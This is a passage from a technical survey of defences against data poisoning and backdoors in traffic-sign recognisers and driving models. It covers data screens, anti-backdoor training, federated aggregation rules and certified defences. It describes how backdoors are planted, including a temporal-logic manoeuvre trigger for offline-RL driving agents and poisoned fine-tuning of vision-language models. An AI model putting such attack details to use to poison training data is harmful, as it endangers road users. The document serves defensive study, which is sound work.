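Screens that drop outliers also drop rare but genuine scenes, which a driving system especially needs. The 30 images taken as a car passes a sign are nearly identical. If the sign is bent or half covered in snow, its images form a small, tight group away from the rest of the class, as poisoned images do. Removing 75 images from a class could therefore delete every image of two or three of its most unusual signs, and average accuracy would barely change.

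None of these studies measured this loss on driving data. The nearest evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who compared two ways of choosing the verified clean images. SAGE removed about 200 clean images when the verified set had equal numbers from each class, and 1,500 to 2,200 when the set was chosen purely at random. A driving team should therefore probably verify examples from each important condition, such as snow, glare and tunnels, as well as from each class.

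The team should set flagged images aside instead of deleting them, and group them by physical sign. If the origin record gives the location, a car can go back and record the sign again. A bent sign will still be bent, while an attacker's sticker may be gone or may appear on several other signs along the route. Before accepting a screen, the team should compare how many images the screen removes in each condition and retest the model on a separate set of rare scenes.

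### Choosing a screen

| What the team has | Screen | Extra computing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the number of poisons | Spectral signatures | One extra full training run | Poisons with features like those of clean images |
| Staff who can inspect suspicious groups | Activation clustering | One extra training run, plus one for each group retested | Clean-label backdoors and very small groups |
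| Mostly correct labels and a network trained on clean data | Nearest-neighbour check | One pass over the data and a search for neighbours | Triggers on genuine, correctly labelled signs |
| No trusted set, but a defence that needs one | Meta-Sift | Several short training runs | Finds a clean subset, not all the poison |
| Confirmed poisons and clean examples of every class | SAGE | About 30 minutes once, then 4 minutes per 50,000 small images | Attacks unlike the confirmed ones |

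The sign recogniser's team could start with spectral signatures and activation clustering, since both can use the same first network. Neither is reliable against doctored roadside signs, which account for 300 of the 430 images in the budget. The team may have the best chance of finding those by searching the images for the same marking on signs in different places, because an attacker has to repeat a trigger for the network to learn it.

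## Training methods that limit what poisoned examples can do

Some poisoned images will get past the screens, most likely those of doctored roadside signs. The team can still reduce their influence by changing how it trains the network. Several methods track how the network learns each example, then discard or unlearn the suspicious ones. Others limit the influence of every example, without having to identify the poisoned ones. The evidence for most of these methods is experimental. Training with a proven limit on the effect of poisoned examples is a separate approach.

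### Anti-backdoor learning

A network often learns a backdoor faster than the real task. It has to combine many features to recognise a stop sign in all weathers, but it only has to associate one pattern with one label to learn a backdoor. The loss on poisoned images may therefore fall well below the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data).

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) turns this difference into a defence, known as ABL, that needs no trusted data:

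1. Train on all the data for a few epochs. Whenever an example's loss falls below a set floor, push it back up. Clean examples then stay near the floor, while poisoned ones tend to drop through it.
2. Set aside a small, fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest loss.
3. Train on the remaining examples until the network classifies them well.
4. Unlearn the examples set aside, by shifting the weights in the direction that raises their loss.

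If $I$ is the set of isolated examples and $S$ the size of the training set, the method as a whole aims for

$$\min_\Theta \; \frac{1}{S-|I|}\sum_{i \notin I} \mathcal{L}_i(\Theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \mathcal{L}_i(\Theta)$$

The program only has to isolate some of the poisoned images. They all train the model to associate the same trigger with the same label, so unlearning some of them also weakens the effect of the rest.

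The method fails when the network learns the backdoor slowly. Zhao and Wressnegger (*Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, 2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with a small square as the trigger. With 10% of the images poisoned, the loss on poisoned images was clearly lower than on clean ones. With 1% poisoned, the sign recogniser's poisoning budget, the gap disappeared. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training, and note that it covered only simple BadNets-style attacks.

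If the loss doesn't separate poisoned images from clean ones, ABL isolates easy clean images and makes the network unlearn them. This damages the model even when the data isn't poisoned. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) applied ABL to the unpoisoned German sign benchmark, and the network reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for one trained normally.

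### A-ABL: a rough split followed by adversarial training

A-ABL, which Zhao and Wressnegger proposed in 2024, replaces the loss with a test of how easily a tiny change to an image's pixels changes the network's answer. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

1. Train a first network on all the data for 20 epochs.
2. Try to make it misclassify each training image by changing every pixel value by at most 2 out of 255, in five small steps. Discard the images whose classification survives. The program sets the cut-off automatically, at the point that best divides the resulting losses into two groups.
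3. Train a new network on the remaining images with adversarial training, which alters each image to raise the loss before the network learns from it.

The last stage solves

$$\min_\Theta \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, z_i\big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to image $i$ and $\epsilon$, here 8 out of 255, is the largest change to any pixel value. The program takes ten steps to find each $\delta_i$, so this stage needs roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

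Each stage deals with a different kind of trigger. A small, bright square is such a strong cue that tiny pixel changes can't override it, so the second stage discards the images that contain it. Subtler triggers, such as a faint picture laid over the whole image, are as easy to disrupt as ordinary features. The second stage misses images with these triggers, but adversarial training disrupts the triggers as the network learns.

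Zhao and Wressnegger tested this on the German sign benchmark with 10% of the training images poisoned. The attack success rates were:

| Trigger | ABL | Adversarial training alone | A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Faint picture over the whole image (Blend) | 98% | 14% | 2% |
| Faint pattern that differs between images (SSBA) | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 100% | 2% | 3% |

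The split removed every image with the small patch, but it also discarded many clean images, keeping only 56% of the dataset. On unpoisoned data it kept 49%. Against the warping attack, it raised the share of poisoned images from 10% to 15.7%. The backdoor then succeeded 99% of the time after ordinary training and 3% of the time after adversarial training.

A-ABL's main drawback is lower accuracy. The network classified only 87.4% of test images correctly on the unpoisoned sign benchmark. Few teams could accept that in a car, even though the network also resists small pixel changes at runtime. At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, A-ABL kept the success rate of all six tested attacks below 5%. It did worst against the warping attack at a 20% poisoning rate, where the backdoor succeeded 14% of the time and accuracy dropped to 72%. That attack also adds two harmlessly warped images for each poisoned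 one, so the attacker had altered 60% of the dataset.

### Coreset selection

A coreset is a subset of a dataset on which a network trains almost as well as on the whole. The 2026 method, ABCS, looks for a coreset with almost no poisoned images. It measures the network's uncertainty about each image as entropy, which is zero when the network assigns all its probability to one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly over all classes. Poisoned images tend to reach low entropy early and stay there, so ABCS keeps the images whose entropy remains high.

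The score of an image is its average entropy over $T$ epochs:

$$\text{CENT}(x_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{norm}\Big(-\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_t(c \mid x_i)\,\log p_t(c \mid x_i)\Big)$$

Here $p_t(c \mid x_i)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$ in epoch $t$, and "norm" rescales each epoch's values to run from 0 to 1. The method has three stages:

1. Train on all the data for 10 epochs. Use the average entropy of the correctly classified images as a threshold, and set the coreset's size to the number of images above it.
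2. For another 40 epochs, train on all the data, then briefly retrain on the most uncertain images with softened labels, then add each image's entropy to its score. With 43 classes, a softened label gives the labelled class a probability of about 12% and every other class about 2%. This keeps the network unsure of hard clean images and widens their distance from the poisoned ones.
3. Keep the images with the highest scores and train a new network on them from scratch.

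Averaging over epochs is essential. When Zhao and Wressnegger selected images from a single epoch, the amount of poison in the selection varied widely and was often large. This worsened late in training, when the network had high confidence in nearly all its predictions.

They tested ABCS on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks. Seven poisoned 5% of the data, and the eighth, a clean-label attack, poisoned half of the target class. The coresets held 54% to 58% of the images, and at most 0.54% of those were poisoned. The average attack success rate was 1.8%, and accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defence. On the unpoisoned sign benchmark, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 98.1%, and the whole procedure took three quarters of the normal training time because the final network trained on fewer images.

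Earlier methods of this kind try to recover every clean image to preserve accuracy, so they have to decide about many borderline cases. In their conference slides, Zhao and Wressnegger argue that an imprecise split is more robust, and that the quality of the selected images matters more than their number. One of their tests supports this directly: with a simplified version of the method, the warping backdoor was largely gone when they kept 40% of the images but remained fairly strong when they kept 50%. The comparison with earlier methods is less conclusive because ABCS also selects images by a different measure, which could explain its better results.

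ABCS may suit driving data better than screens that drop outliers, because it tends to select images that are hard to learn, such as a sign half covered in snow. A sign with a false label is probably hard to learn too, so ABCS could also select the 50 false labels in the sign recogniser's budget. An adaptive attacker would try to make poisoned images hard to learn. The strongest attack in the tests, Adaptive Blend, still succeeded 5.7% of the time, and no theory predicts when the method will fail.

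### Simulated poison, a defensive backdoor and trimmed losses

Adversarial training can also make a network more resistant to poisoning. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping and colleagues, 2021), the training program simulates an attack in every batch. It picks some images as targets and slightly alters others so that learning from them would make the network misclassify the targets. It then trains the network on the altered images and the targets together, all correctly labelled, which gradually makes the network less sensitive to such changes. Geiping and colleagues report that the defence withstands adaptive attackers and reduces accuracy less than DP-SGD, the method described below. A team still has to choose which attack to simulate, and generating new poison for every batch slows training considerably.

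In the **Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB)** method, the team training the model adds a backdoor of its own. For the sign recogniser, it could put a coloured border around some trusted images and label each with the next class number, so that class 14 becomes class 15. In operation, software adds the border to every image and subtracts one from the class number the network outputs. If an image also contains an attacker's trigger, the team can make its own backdoor override the attacker's by using a larger trigger and giving it more weight in training.

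The border has to stay secret, because an attacker who knew what it looked like could design a trigger to override it. The car also depends on a backdoor for every correct answer, so a mistake in adding the border would affect every sign. Any monitor that uses the network's activations would need to be calibrated on images with the border.

Trimmed losses take a simpler approach, which is to ignore the examples the network fits worst. If the program sorts the losses from lowest to highest and expects at most $k$ poisoned examples, it minimises

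$$\sum_{i=1}^{S-k} \mathcal{L}_{(i)}(\Theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest loss. This works against scattered false labels, which disagree with the many correct ones. It is a poor defence against backdoors, because the network fits those examples easily and the program keeps them. It also drops rare scenes, which usually have high losses.

### Gradient clipping with noise

An attacker gains the most from examples that cause large changes to the weights. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which researchers developed to protect the privacy of people in a dataset, limits how much any single example can change them. For each example in a batch of $B$, the program computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss and shortens it if it is longer than a limit $C$. It then adds random noise to the sum:

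$$\tilde g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big), \qquad \Theta \leftarrow \Theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \tilde g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. No clipped gradient is longer than $C$, so adding one example to the sum moves the weights by at most $\eta C / B$ in that step. Suppose $C$ is 1, a clean image has a gradient of length 0.5, and a poisoned image has a gradient of length 20. Clipping reduces the poisoned image's influence from 40 times that of the clean image to twice. The noise then hides part of the poisoned image's remaining influence.

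The bound applies to each example separately, so 430 poisoned images that all push the weights in the same direction can move them 430 times as far as one could. Clean images do little to counter this because they don't contain the trigger.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, looked for signs of poisoning in gradients. They trained models on small images of clothing, some of which they poisoned by overlaying a coat on a dress or adding a white square. Poisoned examples produced gradients that were longer than those of clean examples and pointed in different directions. With the overlaid images, the difference in length was larger when they retrained a finished model, because it had already learned the clean examples, so their gradients were small. Clipping gradients may therefore be more useful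 in fine-tuning than in training from scratch.

Hong and colleagues then tested DP-SGD against three attacks, none of which planted a backdoor. It halved the loss of accuracy from randomly flipped labels. It also stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example, and an attacker who used several had to add more. It did little against a stronger attack on general accuracy, though they consider that attack unrealistic. These benefits appeared even with settings too weak to protect privacy. This matters because stronger settings add more noise and usually reduce accuracy more.

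### Backdoors in drivers trained by offline reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested DP-SGD against a driving backdoor triggered by the movement of other cars. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, attacked driving agents trained by offline reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded drives instead of practising on the road. Each recording includes the actions taken and a numerical reward for progress and safe arrival, and the agent is trained to choose the actions that earn the most reward.

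The attacker in this study has access to the dataset, as a dishonest annotation company might, but doesn't know the training algorithm. The attacker adds drives in which two cars carry out a manoeuvre around the agent's car, replaces the agent's recorded action with a sudden left turn or sudden braking, and falsifies the reward. The attack is most effective when both cars pass the agent's car at the same time.

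The researchers generated the manoeuvres by writing conditions such as "this car enters this area between these two moments" in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A simulator drove the attacking cars with ordinary rules for following lanes and overtaking. A program scored how well each drive met the conditions and changed the cars' starting positions and speeds until the score was positive.

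At first, agents also failed in 78% to 100% of scenes that only resembled the trigger, such as one car passing instead of two. The researchers therefore added as many of these similar drives, with the correct actions, as there were poisoned drives. This cut false activations to 9–13% on the two harder types of map. The attacker therefore supplied about twice as much data as the stated poisoning rate of 10% suggests.

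The researchers measured how often the agent failed to reach its destination safely in 100 simulated drives. With the two passing cars as the trigger, a poisoned agent trained with the algorithm Coptidice failed every time on all three types of map. A clean agent failed in 0% to 23% of drives without the trigger. The poisoned agent drove about as well as a clean one when the trigger was absent, though its failure rate on the hardest maps rose from 18% to between 21% and 33%. More complicated manoeuvres were harder to teach, and the lowest failure rates with Coptidice were 56% for the left turn and 53% for braking. On the hardest maps, the attack had no visible effect on an agent that imitated the recorded actions. It failed in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without.

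Chen, Feng and colleagues tried two defences during training, trajectory smoothing and DP-SGD. Trajectory smoothing evens out abrupt changes in the recorded movements before training. It reduced the braking backdoor's failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31%, although a clean agent never failed on the easiest maps. The left-turn backdoor's failure rate stayed at 100%, though the agent got a little further before it crashed. Its average reward on the easiest maps rose from 7 to 67, compared with 388 for a clean agent. DP-SGD left the failure rate at 100% for both backdoors and barely changed the reward.

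The researchers suggest that smoothing failed against the left turn because turning combines steering with speed, which is harder to smooth away than braking. They think DP-SGD failed because the poisoned drives don't have unusually large gradients, so clipping removes little. This is plausible, since the attacking cars drive normally and the 10% of drives that are poisoned all teach the same response. It would also explain why DP-SGD did better in the experiments by Hong and colleagues, where poisoned examples had larger gradients. The researchers tested only poisoning rates from 10% to 40%, so their results don't show whether DP-SGD would help at the sign recogniser's rate of 1%.

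The agents received a list of positions and speeds from the simulator and never processed camera or LiDAR data. In a real car, perception errors might distort the trigger or make it appear by accident.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can also pick up a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair the model after fine-tuning, concentrating on the projector, the layers that convert image features into a form the language model can use.

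Liu and colleagues found that small disturbances affect the projector of a backdoored model much more than that of a clean one. Their method disturbs each layer of the projector, finds the output channels that react most, and resets those channels to their values before fine-tuning. They report that this reduced attack success rates to almost zero over several tasks and preserved normal performance, without slowing the model in use. The method relies on the original values being clean, so it offers no obvious protection when the attacker supplied the pretrained model.

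### Learning from many vehicles' updates

In federated learning, cars train the model themselves and send the manufacturer only the resulting changes to its weights. A central server combines these updates and sends back a new model. The manufacturer never collects the cars' recordings, which protects drivers' privacy but also prevents the manufacturer from screening them. The server usually averages the updates, weighting each by the amount of data the car has. A single car can then change the shared model by any amount if it sends a large enough update.

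Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that extreme values affect less. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the updates from $n$ cars.

The **coordinate median** takes the middle value for each weight separately:

$$u^{(j)} = \text{median}\big(u_1^{(j)}, \dots, u_n^{(j)}\big)$$

where $j$ numbers the weights. The **trimmed mean** also treats each weight separately. It sorts the values, drops the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest, and averages the rest:

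$$u^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{k=b+1}^{n-b} u_{(k)}^{(j)}$$

**Krum** compares whole updates and selects one of them. If the team expects at most $f$ attackers, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ closest neighbours, a set written $N_k$, and picks the update with the smallest total:

$$s_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \|u_k - u_j\|^2$$

Suppose five cars send updates of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and 5.0 for a single weight, and the last car is compromised.

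| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.42 / 5 | 1.084 |
| Coordinate median | Middle of the sorted values | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean, $b = 1$ | (0.10 + 0.11 + 0.12) / 3 | 0.11 |
| Krum, $f = 1$ | 0.10 and 0.11 tie with a score of 0.0002; 5.0 scores about 47.7 | 0.10 or 0.11 |

The median stays between 0.10 and 0.11 whatever value the fifth car sends. An attacker can still push the median towards the same end of this narrow range in every round. The range also widens when honest cars disagree more, and the median offers no protection once attackers make up half of the cars.

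Honest cars send different updates because they drive in different places. Suppose the fifth car is honest but is the only one in the group driving on snow, and it sends 0.60 because the model needs to change more for those conditions. The median is still 0.11 and Krum still picks 0.10 or 0.11, so the shared model learns nothing from the snow. The server can't distinguish this car from an attacker, because all it has to go on is that one update is far from the others. The team could compare each car only with others driving in similar conditions, but some groups would be small, and an attacker could claim to be in one of them.

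Secure aggregation makes inspection harder still, because it lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Many designs use it because an update can reveal something about the recordings behind it. In a simple version, pairs of cars agree on secret random numbers. If a pair's number is 7.3, the first car adds it to its update of 0.10 and sends 7.40, while the second subtracts it from 0.12 and sends −7.18. The random numbers cancel in the total, so the server can still compute the mean of 1.084. It can't find the median or measure distances between updates, because the random numbers hide the individual values. One compromise is to sum the updates in small groups and compare the groups, but this gives up some privacy and lets one attacker corrupt a whole group's sum.

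*SecFedDrive* (Kumar, Ebbrecht and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ordinary weighted average and adds two other checks to a network that predicts steering angles. The first, the residual check, converts each camera frame to greyscale and subtracts the previous one. If the difference exceeds an intensity of 50, the system removes the frame before training. The second uses Neural Cleanse, a method that searches a trained network for the smallest change that would force a particular output. If that change is unusually small, which suggests a backdoor, the system removes the neurons that react to it and retrains the affected weights.

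The SecFedDrive experiments simulated ten cars, of which one, three or five were attackers, using real images from the Udacity dataset and synthetic ones from the CARLA simulator. The trigger was a small green patch inserted digitally. Against FADNet, an existing federated network without SecFedDrive's residual check and Neural Cleanse, the attack succeeded 94% of the time with one attacker and nearly 100% with five. Against SecFedDrive, it succeeded about 2% of the time with one, three or five attackers. The success rate was 32–34% with the residual check alone and about 5% with Neural Cleanse alone, so most of the protection came from Neural Cleanse.

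Several problems make these figures hard to rely on. Kumar and colleagues say that a backdoored car should need an unusually small change, but their formula flags cars that need an unusually large one. They don't state how close a steering angle must be to the attacker's value to count as a success. SecFedDrive does extra work, yet it trained on each car in less than half the time FADNet took, so the two networks must differ in more than their defences.

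The residual check may miss a sticker on a real sign. A patch that appears suddenly in one frame causes a large difference, but a sticker grows gradually in view as the car approaches. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the check might flag a squirrel running into the road, which is the kind of event a driving network needs to learn from. A car under the attacker's full control could skip the check and send its update anyway.

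## Training with a proven limit on the effect of poisoned examples

Experiments can show that a training method stops the attacks researchers tried, but not that it would stop a new one. Some methods can prove that up to a certain number of changes to the training set, whatever they are, will not alter the model's prediction for a given input, such as one image of a stop sign. They compute this number, called a certificate, for each input. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the network and all the data.

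### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one prediction, not to the whole model. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images whose predictions are both correct and certified against a stated number of changes to the training data.

The team doesn't need clean data to compute a certificate. The proof covers every training set that differs from the team's by no more than the certified number of examples. If an attacker inserted nine images and the certificate is 9, the clean data is one of those sets, so a model trained on it would have given the same answer.

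That answer can still be wrong, because a model trained on clean data also makes mistakes. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that certificates of this kind protect against backdoors only if the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. A sticker that covers half of a sign might fool such a model. An attack larger than the certificate covers may still fail, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

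### Deep Partition Aggregation

The best-known method trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe it as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, here a whole number that depends only on the example's own content. Divide it by $k$ and use the remainder to assign the example to one of $k$ partitions.
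2. Train one model on each partition, separately from the others.
3. In operation, run all $k$ models on the image and output the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, choose the one with the lower class number.

Levine and Feizi used the sum of an image's pixel values as its hash. The training also has to be repeatable, so they sorted the examples in each partition and fixed the random seed.

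Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for another class $c'$. The certificate is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the other class would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The guarantee holds because inserting or deleting one example changes only one partition. The other $k-1$ models train on the same data as before with the same seed, so they are identical. One change therefore alters at most one vote. At worst, it moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. After $\rho$ changes, the lead has narrowed by at most $2\rho$, and the formula ensures that the winner is still ahead or wins the tie.

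Suppose the sign recogniser has 50 partitions, and 31 models vote "stop", 12 vote "speed limit" and the other seven vote for various classes. Half the lead is 9.5, so the certificate covers nine insertions or deletions. Nine worst-case changes would leave the vote at 22 to 21, and a tenth could reverse it. The certificate covers only four altered images, because each alteration counts as two changes, removing the original from one partition and possibly adding the altered version to another.

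### Twenty changes against a budget of 430

Levine and Feizi tested the method on the German traffic-sign benchmark, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They also tested a variant that defends against attackers who can change only labels. It first learns features from all the images without their labels, then trains each model with only the labels in that model's partition.

| Data | Permitted changes | Models | Changes certified for half of the test images | Accuracy without an attack |
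|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | Insertions and deletions | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| MNIST | Insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | False labels only | 200 | 99 | 96.3% |
| Traffic signs | False labels only | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |

These were the first certificates for neural networks against arbitrary insertions and deletions, but they cover few changes relative to the size of the sign recogniser's training set. Twenty changes are about 0.05% of its 43,000 images, whereas a 1% attack would insert about 430. One doctored sign would exceed the limit, because the car records 30 images of it. If the hash assigned those images to partitions at random, they would land in about 23 of the 50.

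Adding partitions doesn't solve the problem. With $k$ partitions, the certificate can't exceed $k/2$, so covering 430 inserted images would take at least 860 partitions, each with about 50 images, or roughly one per class. In the traffic-sign test, going from 50 to 100 models reduced the certificate from 20 to 4 because the individual models became so inaccurate. MNIST digits are much easier to learn. Each model was trained on only about 20 images and was right about half the time, but the 3,000 models together were accurate.

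The team could instead hash the location of each physical sign, so that all 30 images of it fall into the same partition. A doctored sign would then affect only one vote, and a certificate of 9 would cover nine of the ten doctored signs in the poisoning budget. But the 43,000 images show only about 1,430 different signs, so each partition would hold about 29 signs, fewer than the 43 classes. This method might suit a carmaker with many times more signs, provided the attacker couldn't falsify the location records.

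The false-label results are more encouraging. The sign recogniser's budget includes 50 false labels from a dishonest contractor, well below the 99 certified with 200 models. However, all the models share features learned from the images, so the proof holds only if the attacker hasn't altered any images, for example by doctoring roadside signs.

### Overlapping partitions and a second vote

The basic method assumes that every poisoned example turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. This is too pessimistic if the affected model already votes for the runner-up. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) use this fact to obtain larger certificates in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*.

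Their method divides the data into $kd$ smaller partitions and gives each partition to $d$ models. There are $kd$ models in total, each still trained on about $1/k$ of the data. Let $V_c$ be the share of all models that vote for class $c$, and $V_{c|j}$ the share among the $d$ models that use partition $j$. A change in partition $j$ then reduces the winner's lead over $c'$ by at most

$$\frac{1}{k}\big(1 + V_{c|j} - V_{c'|j}\big)$$

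The prediction is safe from $\rho$ changes if the $\rho$ largest of these reductions add up to no more than the lead, with a small allowance for ties.

Suppose $k$ is 50 and $d$ is 4, so there are 200 models. Of the four that use one partition, two vote "stop", one votes "speed limit" and one votes for something else. A poisoned example in that partition could reduce the lead of "stop" over "speed limit" by up to 1.25/50, or 2.5 percentage points. Deep Partition Aggregation would assume a reduction of 4 points. Wang and colleagues certified up to 4.77 percentage points more of the traffic-sign test images, with no loss of clean accuracy. The team has to train and run $d$ times as many models as with Deep Partition Aggregation.

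Run-off election, which Wang and Feizi describe as a two-stage vote, can raise the bounds of both methods. The first round selects the two classes with the most votes, and in the second every model chooses between them. In the example with 50 models, seven voted for neither "stop" nor "speed limit". If five of those seven preferred "stop", the count would become 36 to 14, and more than 11 models would have to change their votes to reverse the second round. The certificate must also account for an attacker who changes which classes reach that round, so the gain may be smaller.

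### Cost and accuracy on a larger dataset

Running 50 full-sized networks on every frame would take a lot of computation, but a model trained on a fiftieth of the data may not need to be full-sized. Wang and Feizi divided the width of every layer by $\sqrt{k}$. Computation grows roughly with the square of the width, so running $k$ narrow models should take about as much computation as running one full-width model.

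They tested this on 1.28 million small photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Training sixteen narrow models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for a single wide one. Running them was less efficient than the theory suggests. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14, partly because some of the computation doesn't shrink with the square of the width.

Accuracy dropped more, from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% with three and 18.3% with sixteen. A thousand classes are much harder to learn than 43, so these figures don't predict the loss for road signs. For a quick estimate of how many partitions a task can support, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to reach acceptable accuracy. If a sign recogniser needed 4,000 images, the team could use about ten partitions, and no certificate could exceed 5.

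Voting can also weaken attacks that are too large for the certificate to cover. In one test, Wang and Feizi added a black square to some training images and gave them a false label. With 32 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against one model and 23% against sixteen. With 1,281, it succeeded 99% of the time against both. When they used a single pixel instead of a square, the attack with 1,281 poisoned images succeeded 67% of the time against one model and 0.4% against sixteen.

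Splitting the data also split the poisoned images, so each of the sixteen models saw about 80 of the 1,281. That was enough to learn the large square but not the single pixel. The poisoning rate was the same in every partition, so the result is some evidence from photographs that the number of poisoned images matters as well as the rate. It gives little reassurance about a conspicuous trigger such as a roadside sticker.

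### Bounding every weight that training could reach

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) calculates how far poisoned data could have moved each weight during an ordinary training run, without needing an ensemble. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) developed the method for poisoning, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it to privacy and to the deletion of training examples.

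The team first states what the attacker can do: alter up to $n$ examples in each batch, changing each image by at most $\epsilon$ and each label by at most $\nu$. AGT then keeps a lower limit $\theta_L$ and an upper limit $\theta_U$ for every weight. Both start at the weight's initial value. At each training step, the program finds limits $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$ on the average gradient, allowing for any weights in the current range and any permitted tampering. It then widens the range:

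$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \eta\,\Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \eta\,\Delta_L$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the training also has to clip gradients, as DP-SGD does.

After training, the program passes the ranges through the network to find the lowest and highest score that each class could receive for a given image. A prediction of "stop" has a certificate if its lowest score is above the highest score for every other class.

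AGT's ranges can grow much faster than the real effect of the poison. For example, a model might have one weight, which it outputs for every input, and be trained with a learning rate of 0.1 to minimise half the squared error. In every batch of ten examples, an attacker can shift one label by 0.5, which shifts the average gradient by 0.05. The weight can never move more than 0.05 from its clean value, because each step also pulls it back. However, AGT combines the lowest possible weight with the gradient at the highest possible weight, although the two can't occur together. Its limit on the shift in the weight is therefore 0.08 after 10 steps and 5.8 after 50.

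Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get a useful result from AGT. The method works better for regression and two-class problems than for tasks with many classes. When they compared it with Deep Partition Aggregation on MNIST, with false labels as the only attack, AGT never gave a better certificate. But it needed much less computation, typically less than doubling the training time, while Deep Partition Aggregation needed 3,000 models.

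Steering is a more suitable task because the network outputs a single number. Sosnin and colleagues trained PilotNet on five videos from the Udacity driving dataset, then fine-tuned its final layers on a sixth video with difficult lighting. They assumed the attacker could alter only the steering labels in the sixth video. In their main illustration, the attacker could shift up to 300 labels per batch by at most 0.01 each, which is about 0.6 degrees if the labels are in radians.

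Fine-tuning reduced the network's error on the new video. The upper limit on its mean squared error rose as the researchers allowed more poisoned labels, and how fast it rose depended strongly on the size of the permitted shift. Such a limit could help against a compromised data logger that adds small errors to many measurements, as in the attack by Burbano and colleagues. It doesn't cover an annotator who replaces a few steering angles with sharp turns. A limit on the average error could also hide a large error on one bend, so the team should also check the range of steering angles for individual images.

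AGT is weaker against backdoors. In a test on retinal scans, certified accuracy fell below 50% when a trigger could change each pixel value by 0.009, even with no poisoned training data.

### Exact certificates and certificates that include the trigger

AGT is sound, meaning it never certifies a prediction the attacker could change, but it isn't complete, because it fails to certify many safe predictions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is both. The method expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Some of the unknowns, such as whether the attacker flips a particular label, have to be whole numbers. If the solver finishes, it returns the worst possible attack and therefore an exact limit on the damage.

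The solver finishes only for tiny models. Sosnin and colleagues used a single linear layer with at most ten inputs and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. With more flips, it still produced a valid limit, but not an exact one. The result also applies to only one random seed and one order of the data. For now, the method is mainly useful for showing how loose the limits from faster methods are, since those methods certified no predictions on the same small problems.

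In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) prove a limit that covers the trigger as well as the poisoned data. They train thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the data with random noise added to the images. They also add noise to the test image, then count the models' votes. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a sample of 100 images contains one poisoned image on average and none 37% of the time. The noise weakens the effect of any poisoned images in the sample.

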